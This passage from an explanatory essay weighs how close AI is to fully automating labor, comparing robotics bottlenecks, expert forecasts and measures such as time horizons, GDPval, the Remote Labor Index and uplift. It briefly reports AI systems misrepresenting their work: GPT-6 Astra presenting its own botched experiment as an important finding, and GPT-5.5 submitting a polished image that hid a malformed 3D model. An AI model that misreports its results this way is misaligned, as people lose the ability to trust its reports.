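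Lee's main argument is that in many jobs a robot could do 99% of the work, but a person would have to be there for the rare problems that make up the other 1%. If a mine in Chile needs someone to free a jammed machine, that person has to be in Chile. The bottleneck formula is too optimistic about such jobs because it counts only the minutes of human work, but a miner who must stay on site all day for five minutes of work costs a full day's wages. Someone also has to replace cables on telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect them. Lee thinks a modern economy would need far more than the few thousand people Cotra asks about, perhaps tens of millions.

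Rare problems also make progress hard to forecast. Lee recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's driverless-car software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard to predict. Even when the technology works, expansion takes years because of the need to build factories and get permits. Lee once wrote that small sidewalk delivery robots were about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company that makes them is far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough.

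Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds back humanoid robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, but they are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful, and we could learn a good deal about automating physical work from progress in software. Lee points to the bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Better software would not stop an elbow motor from wearing out. Lee suggests that matching the human body might be like building a bird. Airplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

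Even if Cotra is right about robots' brains, the number of robots would still be a limit. If manufacturers make 10,000 this year and double production every year, it will take about 13 years to make the first 100 million. If they quadruple it every year, it will take a little over seven. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once a good design is in mass production, so the dispute is over whether that stage has begun.

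Chip factories raise a different problem, because much of the knowledge that keeps them running exists only in the heads of their staff. Lee suggests that if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI companies already need more chips than the factories can make, so there is a lot of money in training AI to do this work. A sufficiently capable AI could also learn as a new employee does, by reading the manuals, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

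The direct evidence on whether software trends carry over to physical work is limited and mostly discouraging. METR's time horizon for making coffee is two minutes, far below its horizons for software, but this is a single data point, and no trend for physical work has a record comparable to the one for software. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) noted that robotics had no good benchmarks. It also argued that benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines, so it would be absurd to draw one through the poor scores robots would get, which might put success centuries away. Software progress may well carry over to planning and controlling physical work, but we can infer little from it about batteries, robot hands or the number of robots.

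One of Erdil's forecasts offers an early test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with Kokotajlo and Erdil, he expects that by 2027 AI will control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### The case against today's task list

Arguments about weak links start from a list of things machines can't do now. Erdil, who wrote the essay for Epoch AI's newsletter and now works at Google DeepMind, argues that relying on such a list is itself a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that whatever AI can't do today will stay out of reach.

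Earlier lists of what AI can and can't do have become outdated. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Machine learning soon made that false. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images, all of which had become central to AI by 2025.

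Erdil finds the same mistake in an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In the calculation, language models could affect 20% of work, measured by wages, and automating 23% of that work would be profitable, which amounts to 4.6% of the economy. Costs for this 4.6% fall by about 15%, so its productivity rises by nearly 18%, and 4.6% of 18% is about 0.8%. Erdil considers this a reasonable forecast for slightly better language models, but not for ten years of AI progress, because most of the gains will come from tasks that AI can't do yet.

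The same objection applies to the 19% that Jones and Tonetti calculate for computer work, because that calculation assumes automation stops at a fixed third of the economy. The objection applies less to their simulations, in which machines keep taking over new tasks.

Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain instead of extrapolating trends. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it learns what it knows by the age of 30 with about 10²⁴ operations. AI companies already have the computing power to match both figures, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while people have used at most about 10³⁰ on the search so far. Erdil assumes the search is equally likely to succeed in each of the 15 factors of ten in between. Computing used for the search should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of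 the 15, so he puts the chance of success by then at 20%. He halves that to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because companies can also make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

This calculation avoids the mistake in the old lists, but its result comes mainly from assuming that every factor of ten is equally likely, and there is no evidence for or against that. It still extends a trend, the growth of computing power. It also covers only what brains do, so an AI that passed this test would still need robotic hardware to do physical work.

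Erdil expects AI to match people first at tasks where it has much more data than they do and where evolution has given people little advantage. AI would then match people at scientific reasoning before it matched them at sight and movement, which evolution has refined for millions of years. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, and Jones and Tonetti rely on it too. If this pattern holds, research could be automated well before physical work such as plumbing.

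### Could automated research clear the bottlenecks?

AI that automates research might invent better robots, or something that replaces them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides this argument into two steps. The first is that AI improves very quickly once it does all AI research, through the feedback loop that METR and Davidson examined. Epoch AI's researchers find this step quite plausible. The second is that enough highly capable AI workers could then transform the physical world within a few years. Almost nobody has tested this second step.

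They propose choosing a technology, assuming a certain number of AI workers with certain abilities, and estimating how long those workers would need. The only public example they could think of is Damon Binder's study of solar power. Binder designed a minimal system that robots could build and found that its capacity could double within weeks. If that is right, energy would not hold back an automated economy for long. But Binder assumes plentiful robot labor, which Lee expects to be scarce.

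AI may also be able to automate physical work without robots. Cotra suggests in Asterisk that very capable AI could direct people in laboratories and develop tiny machines, partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

An automated economy could also skip some tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of human researchers writing memos to summarize a project's main results for their colleagues. AI systems doing the research might share that information in some other way. A list of human tasks can therefore overstate what AI still needs to learn to do.

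More intelligence would do little to shorten some delays. Narayanan points out that testing a medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, which is why he doubts that superintelligence would quickly cure cancer. But such delays don't create a need for human workers, since machines might run the whole trial and still have to wait ten years for the result. The delays would keep growth below the most dramatic forecasts, even in an economy where nobody has to work.

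### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, are the best-known defenders of the view that change will be slow. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI as a tool that people adopt and control, as opposed to a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

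In the July keynote, Narayanan argues that today's models could transform the economy without further improvement. The obstacles are poor reliability, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and laws that forbid the use of AI. Organizations will deal with these gradually, over a couple of decades. No laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work, because laboratories don't control these obstacles.

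His team's measurements support the point about reliability. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy on two benchmarks rose sharply, while a combined measure of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The measure covered whether a model gives consistent results, notices its own failures and avoids irreversible damage, such as deleting a company's data. A company can use an agent that succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time by giving it just those tasks, but if the agent fails unpredictably 30% of the time, someone has to watch everything it does.

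Legal responsibility may hold back automation for longer than any technical obstacle. Someone has to be accountable when software fails or a treatment goes wrong, and many laws require a human professional. Narayanan wants to keep such requirements in some areas and calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI behaves well. These laws deliberately create a bottleneck that would slow adoption however capable machines became, but they don't affect whether machines could do the work.

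Much of the normal-technology view concerns adoption in this sense, so it is compatible with an early date for full automation as defined here. The view is weakest where it assumes that people will have to remove the obstacles to adoption themselves. A capable agent could do much of the work of connecting AI to a hospital's records and could learn unwritten knowledge by watching staff, but it could not change the law or speed up a clinical trial. Narayanan says the framework holds only until some break, such as AI that improves itself, though he expects that even then human work would not end at once.

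### Dated forecasts

Forecasts of economy-wide automation differ by decades, partly because they define it differently. The table compares five forecasts, which cover three different milestones.

| Forecaster | What machines must be able to do | Includes physical work | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | Outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
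| The same panel, superforecasters | The same | No | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | In the usual sense, yes | 2040 |
| Cotra | Sustain and expand AI without people | Yes | Before about 2036 |
| Lee | The same as Cotra | Yes | About 2076 |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The AI has to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

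This milestone falls well short of full automation because it leaves out physical work and up to a tenth of the tasks in every office job. By the bottleneck formula, the remaining tenth would limit those jobs to a tenfold speed-up. A company also has little reason to replace an accountant with an AI that costs five times as much.

The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and gave 2050 as the median date if that happens. A forecaster with these views would reach an overall 50% chance around 2057. The conditional range is wide, from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065.

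The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If AI can already complete tasks of a little over five hours at that success rate, as METR's November figures imply, it would reach eight hours in about two months at the current pace, or four at METR's earlier estimate of the pace. This doesn't refute the 2050 date, because someone can expect rapid progress on software tests and still think that automating whole occupations will take decades. But the panel answered before METR's November results, and its members may have changed their dates since.

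Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart, the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. The answers also varied by 10 to 15 years depending on how the same definition was worded.

Erdil's date for full automation, 2040, is ten years earlier than the panel's date for a less demanding milestone. His forecast also seems to have moved closer. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean the 2050s. In November, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enormously within three years without extra computing power, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel described this as their main disagreement. Erdil's forecast of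 full automation within about 14 years therefore mostly doesn't depend on such a sudden speed-up.

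## Which measures would show progress toward full automation better?

The time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, has the steadiest trend of any measure of AI ability. But METR measures it almost entirely on software tasks, and nobody knows what time horizon would mean that people are no longer needed. Several groups prefer other measures. A measure used to forecast full automation should cover much of the economy, resemble real work, have a recognizable end point and show a trend long enough to extend. The table compares the time horizon with the other measures on these points.

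| Measure | Work it covers | Realism | End point | Trend so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Mostly software | Self-contained tasks | Unclear, perhaps infinite | Seven years, steady |
| Office tasks written by experts | 44 occupations | Self-contained tasks | Parity with professionals, already passed | Short |
| Freelance projects | Mostly design and multimedia | Real projects, no contact with the client | Work as good as a professional's | One year, steep |
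| Tasks from one's own job | One workplace | High | Good enough to hand over | Two rounds of tests |
| Workers' ratings | Text tasks in most occupations | Realistic, but only the text | Usable without edits | 15 months |
| Uplift | Mostly programming | Real work | Fairly clear for coding | Short and disputed |
| Revenue | Whatever customers buy | Real purchases | None | Several years, uneven |
| Employment and productivity | Everything | Real economy | Visible only after adoption | Long, but AI's share is hard to isolate |

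The more realistic tests of ability have shorter records, mainly because people have to judge the work, which is slow and expensive.

### A finish line that AI has already crossed

Schrittwieser used GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, to argue that AI's progress extends well beyond software. OpenAI picked 44 occupations that involve a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

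In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the top score in February was 74%. GPT-5.2 Pro earned this score by winning 60% of the comparisons and tying 14%. If ties stayed at 14%, a second professional exactly as good as the first would win 43% and score 57%. AI had therefore already passed the professionals' level on these tasks.

The 44 occupations still employed people, and the economic effects of AI were still small. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that GDPval has therefore failed as an early sign of automation, despite the work of hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. Ho sees this as a problem with benchmarks in general. Developers want to run them quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with a definite end, and the results don't carry over to messy jobs.

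Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval leaves out parts of real jobs. Each task comes as a single prompt with only the necessary files. The AI can't ask the client what they meant, and it doesn't need to know the company's strategy. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast or plan for a period that has since passed, so a model might find the answer online. Brand and Burnham think AI that could get a perfect score would change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

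Another benchmark in their comparison, APEX-Agents, includes some of the mess of real work. Its 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law come with folders full of duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The best model scored 30% in February, even though the tasks take experts only two hours on average. But the task writers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the messy folders.

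In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, criticize GDPval for the opposite reason. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP, because the best models already cost more than they are worth for many jobs. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, biology and the improvement of AI itself. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

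This is a sensible way to compare the newest models, and it would also suit a forecaster who thinks automated research will quickly lead to the automation of everything else. But full automation requires machines to do every task as cheaply as people, so a measure of it has to include the jobs for which the best models are too expensive.

### Freelance projects and Marcus's prediction

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses real jobs instead of invented ones. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects come from 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The developers chose projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so most involve design, video, sound or 3D models. For one project,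 a freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The table shows how this rate has risen. The scores for the last four models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the rest come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column gives the logit of the rate, which is zero at 50%.

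| Model | Automation rate | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, late 2025 | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | −1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.4 |

Progress on a percentage scale is easy to miss when scores are near zero. Around mid-2026, HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* told employers that the score had "barely moved" in six months. It had risen from 2.5% to 4.2%, which is as large a gain in logits as going from 40% to 53%, and within months it was several times higher.

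In May, Marcus wrote of a "strong intuition" that Claude Mythos would score under 20% on the RLI, and perhaps under 10%. The Center for AI Safety's list has no score for Mythos, but Fable 5's 15.8% suggests that the 20% limit was about right for models of that period. The limit was much less useful as a guide to later progress, since Fable 5.2 had scored more than 40% by November.

Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety now allows 24 hours, installs more than 30 professional programs and has a separate critic agent review the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. An employer would use the best available setup, so the new scores are a better guide to what AI can do. But a line drawn from 2.5% to 41.3% exaggerates how fast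 the models themselves improved.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on older models, where people had accepted 3.3% of the work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. A graph based on the judge's scores would have shown a fivefold increase when the real increase was less than twofold. One reason is that checking the work requires the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture it submitted of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge had to open the design file to see that the 3D model was malformed. OpenAI's internal success rates may have a similar weakness, since an AI agent also judges which attempts succeed.

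The logit of the score rose by about 3.3 in roughly a year. If we ignore these problems and assume the same pace continues, the score would reach 90% in another nine months and 99% in about a year and a half. These estimates are very uncertain because Fable 5.2 alone accounts for more than a quarter of the rise.

The right end point is also lower than 100%. If a second freelancer did all 240 projects, evaluators would probably prefer the first one's work on many of them, so the second might score 60% or 70%. In that case Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, is much closer to human level than it would be if human level were 100%. Paying some freelancers to redo a sample of the projects would show what score counts as human level.

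Cost per acceptable project matters too. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, while clients had paid about $600 on average. If the agent always spent the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950, including spending on failures. At Fable 5.2's success rate, with the same spending per project, the cost would be about $360. The client would still have to work out which deliveries were acceptable.

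### Trying to automate one's own job

As an alternative to benchmarks, Ho proposes regularly giving AI tasks that people do at work and checking whether the results are good enough to use. In February, he tried this with three parts of his job at Epoch AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and estimated when AI would succeed on its first try.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
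|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | So many small errors that rewriting was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Most text copied, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the article, Ho gave Claude two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments. Claude fixed some problems and introduced others. The publishing task is tedious and takes a person about two hours. At one point, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

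These tests have the clearest end point of all the measures, because the person who would use the work decides whether to use it. But Ho had little to extrapolate from. For the website, a well-defined software task, he could start from METR's line. For writing, he saw no trend to extend and relied on "vibes-based forecasting". He also doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks, because he would switch to work AI still did badly, such as asking good follow-up questions in a podcast interview.

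Hong and colleagues expanded the trial in October with tasks from more people, including graphic design and planning research. The best models met an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Hong and colleagues still count every task as a failure, because someone would have to find and fix the remaining faults. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

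AI did pass one task, which was making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test. Handing over a task this way is progress toward automation, but removing it from the test makes the average score a poor measure of that progress. If Epoch AI drops every task that AI masters, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more tasks. It would be better to plot the number of tasks handed over.

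An employer can learn little about this from a model's high rank on a capability index, because the two top-ranked models on the ECI were among those that fell short in Hong's November test.

### A rising tide or a crashing wave

Epoch AI's tests cover one small organization. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech instead asked thousands of workers to judge AI on tasks from their own occupations. They started with the U.S. Department of Labor's catalog of job tasks, kept those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time by GPT-4's estimate, and wrote realistic examples of 6,648 of them. Models attempted the examples, and the workers gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the result without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

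The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, counting any rating of 7 or more as a success. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will succeed at 88% to 97% of tasks, depending on task length. If success requires work better than an average worker's, they project 78% to 91%.

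The MIT team's most surprising result is that task length has little effect on success. Making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about seven percentage points. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6, the same change would lower it from 60% to 17%. The MIT team's slope is equivalent to a β of about 0.08, less than a seventh as steep as METR's.

Mertens and colleagues call a steep curve a "crashing wave". As models improve, they quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a given length to almost always succeeding, and then do the same with longer tasks. A flat curve is a "rising tide", in which success rates rise together on tasks of all lengths. The table shows the effect of raising the logit by one on two curves that both start at 60% success for 90-minute tasks.

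| Task length | Steep curve, before and after | Flat curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 91% → 97% | 66% → 84% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% → 80% | 60% → 80% |
| 15 hours | 17% → 36% | 53% → 76% |
| 40 hours | 8% → 19% | 51% → 74% |

Someone whose work consists of week-long tasks would get little help from AI on the steep curve until it could handle tasks of that length. On the flat curve, AI would already be doing half of those tasks acceptably, giving the worker years of warning.

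The flat curve also makes doubling times misleading. When task length has so little effect on success, a tiny improvement is enough to double the length of task models can do at a given success rate. The MIT team's data imply that this length doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months, but the underlying improvement is slower. Going from 60% to 70% success in 15 months raises the logit of the success rate by about 0.03 a month. On METR's tasks, a doubling every 3.6 months with β at 0.6 raises it by about 0.17 a month, nearly six times as fast. The MIT data would also imply that the best models of late 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about 2,000 hours, a full working year, although no task in the study was nearly that long.

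The curves may differ because, as Mertens and colleagues show, the slope can reflect how many of a task's steps depend on one another. A program that takes two days to write may fail because of one early mistake, whereas a long report with a weak paragraph may still be acceptable. Errors in the data could also flatten the curve. Workers estimated how long the tasks take, and if those estimates are noisy, many "long" tasks are really short ones. But on the RLI, where the Center for AI Safety used times reported by the freelancers who had done the projects, success doesn't fall with length at all. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. For work outside software, length seems to be a poor guide to what AI can do.

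The high success rates, including the projected 88% to 97%, also cover only a selected part of each job. The study leaves out purely physical work and tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones AI couldn't help with. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, because models only had to do the part that involves text. They can't do the physical repairs, such as fixing a boiler.

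Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at the same pace, and they see several reasons for a slowdown. That label now looks doubtful because their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic and the jump on the RLI.

### How much faster people work

Researchers can measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, instead of testing AI alone. METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. It randomly split real tasks from open-source software projects into two groups and let experienced developers use AI on only one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

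METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, and probably by more than the measured uplift. The experiment gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI makes half of someone's tasks three times as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast. Their overall uplift is 1.6, but if they keep the first half out of the study, researchers will measure 1.1. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is no longer a good measure of how fast they work.

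Even so, Lifland and colleagues call uplift their favorite basis for predicting the Automated Coder. They extrapolate (uplift − 1), because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

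This method depends less on the choice of end point, which is an advantage. The group's full model uses an end point of 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by less than four months. For time horizons, choosing 125 work-years instead of one work-month adds more than ten doublings. But the starting point is uncertain, because nobody agrees on today's uplift. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other assumptions and changes only the uplift in August 2026.

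| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings to reach 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's follow-up | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's follow-up | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate, for all AI research work | 4.8 | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in April | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The growth rate is also uncertain. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. They suspect that employees overestimate their uplift but argue that a constant bias would hardly affect the doubling time. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were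 wrong even about whether AI helped, which is a reason to worry about the bias itself. If the trial's result held for programmers in general, (uplift − 1) was negative in early 2025 and can't have been doubling, so any exponential trend began later.

Another limitation of uplift is that its trend line can be used to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, but not when people will no longer be needed. By the bottleneck formula, people get a 20-fold uplift when AI instantly does 95% of their work. When AI does all of it, no human worker is left to speed up and the uplift is infinite. A line drawn through finite values never reaches infinity.

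Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, doubt that any single number is enough. They want AI companies to also track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how much of the research budget goes to computers instead of people. Each figure can mislead by itself. For example, the share spent on computers rises when a company trains a larger model, even if the company automates nothing. If that share rose while research staff shrank and progress continued, automation would be a much more likely explanation.

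### Work that needs a body

None of these measures covers physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) fills part of the gap with an index of how well today's robots can do the tasks in American jobs. Robots can do three quarters of physical tasks, amounting to 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. They can do only 0.3% of job tasks at a competitive price. Driving and warehouse work score high, while nursing and general repairs score low because robots fail at most of the tasks involved, even in carefully controlled surroundings.

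Full automation depends on cost as well as ability, so the relevant figure is much closer to 0.3% than to three quarters. Anthropic estimates that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past.

Robots' abilities have grown slowly too. Anthropic estimates that about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots has come within their reach each year. At that rate, it takes 34 years to halve what remains. These are the only trend lines here for physical work, and they suggest full automation is much further off than any of the software graphs do. But they come from decades when robots had no capable AI to control them. If Cotra is right that this was the main obstacle, robots should soon start gaining tasks much faster, but if Lee is right about the hardware, the rate should stay near 2% a year.

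### Revenue and jobs

One advantage of revenue as a measure is that it shows what customers will pay for the work. Lifland and colleagues use it as one of their three methods, and other forecasters extrapolate it much further. Marcus mocks one extrapolation, which puts Anthropic's revenue at $2 trillion in 2030, as another trillion-pound baby.

OpenAI's figures for autumn 2026 show how such a line can mispredict. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, from The Next Web (November 2026), reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. At that pace, revenue grows by a fifth every two months. But according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, in Fortune (December 2026), annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. A straight line would have predicted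 $60 billion. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence that demand has reached a limit, just as six months of low scores on the RLI were weak evidence that agents had stalled. The data also cover only one company, which may have lost customers to competitors. Even the level of revenue is open to dispute, because the $70 billion that the press widely reported in September counted sales through partners in full, as Axios (October 2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

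A bigger problem is that revenue can fall because AI gets better or cheaper. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high on the RLI. If competition pushes the price of AI work down toward the cost of electricity and chips, machines could do everything for a small fraction of what people now earn. So no level of revenue corresponds to full automation. Computers, for example, spread everywhere while their share of income fell, a decline that Jones and Tonetti use as evidence of weak links.

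Employment and productivity statistics cover the whole economy, including kinds of work that test developers forgot. But they measure adoption, which can come long after AI becomes able to do the work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) presents two survey-based indexes, one for occupations and one for the tasks within them, and finds that workplace use of AI is "widespread but shallow". Such use would have little effect on national productivity because of bottlenecks, even if AI could already do much more.

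Comparing occupations is more informative than tracking national totals. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. An economist could look for the same pattern in jobs that involve the text tasks workers rated for the MIT team. If employment fell first where workers most often rated AI's work usable without edits, the ratings would be a good early sign of automation. Otherwise, they would have the same problem as GDPval.

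### What would count against each measure

People choose a measure partly based on what they are trying to predict. Cotra favors time horizons because they make test results intuitive, and they still have the best record for software research. The flat curves in the RLI and the MIT study are the strongest evidence against using time horizons for other work. The case for using them there would weaken further if METR's horizon reached a working month and Epoch AI's staff still had to redo most of what AI produced for them.

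Ho prefers subjective grades on a few real tasks to precise scores on unrealistic ones. His forecasts are specific enough to be proven wrong. By his estimates, it would be surprising if AI succeeded at any of his three tasks before the end of 2026, and if it still failed at all of them in 2030, that would suggest he had been too optimistic. But if AI passed every task in Epoch AI's collection and the institute still needed as many people as before, the collection would have missed the work that mattered, which is Ho's criticism of GDPval.

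Lifland and colleagues say that a reliable experiment finding an uplift of only 1.2 would move Kokotajlo's simple forecast later by a year. METR's follow-up doesn't establish the size of the uplift because its design failed, and neither do Anthropic's surveys, because employees may misjudge how much AI helps them. A company could get better evidence by sharply limiting AI use in randomly chosen teams for a month and comparing their output with that of other teams, though few companies would want to pay for it.

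The rising-tide account in Mertens and colleagues' MIT study would be in doubt if newer models produced a steep curve within individual occupations, or if success on some group of tasks leaped within a few months. The RLI's rise from 21% to 41% with a single model looks a little like such a leap, but it came on freelance projects of every length, and these are largely visual work, which the MIT study leaves out.

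Marcus chose the RLI and physical jobs as areas where AI would prove weak. His RLI number was reasonable for the model he had in mind but was out of date within six months. He also expected Mythos to bring no meaningful improvement in physical jobs, but evaluators don't yet have a test of those jobs that they repeat with each new model.
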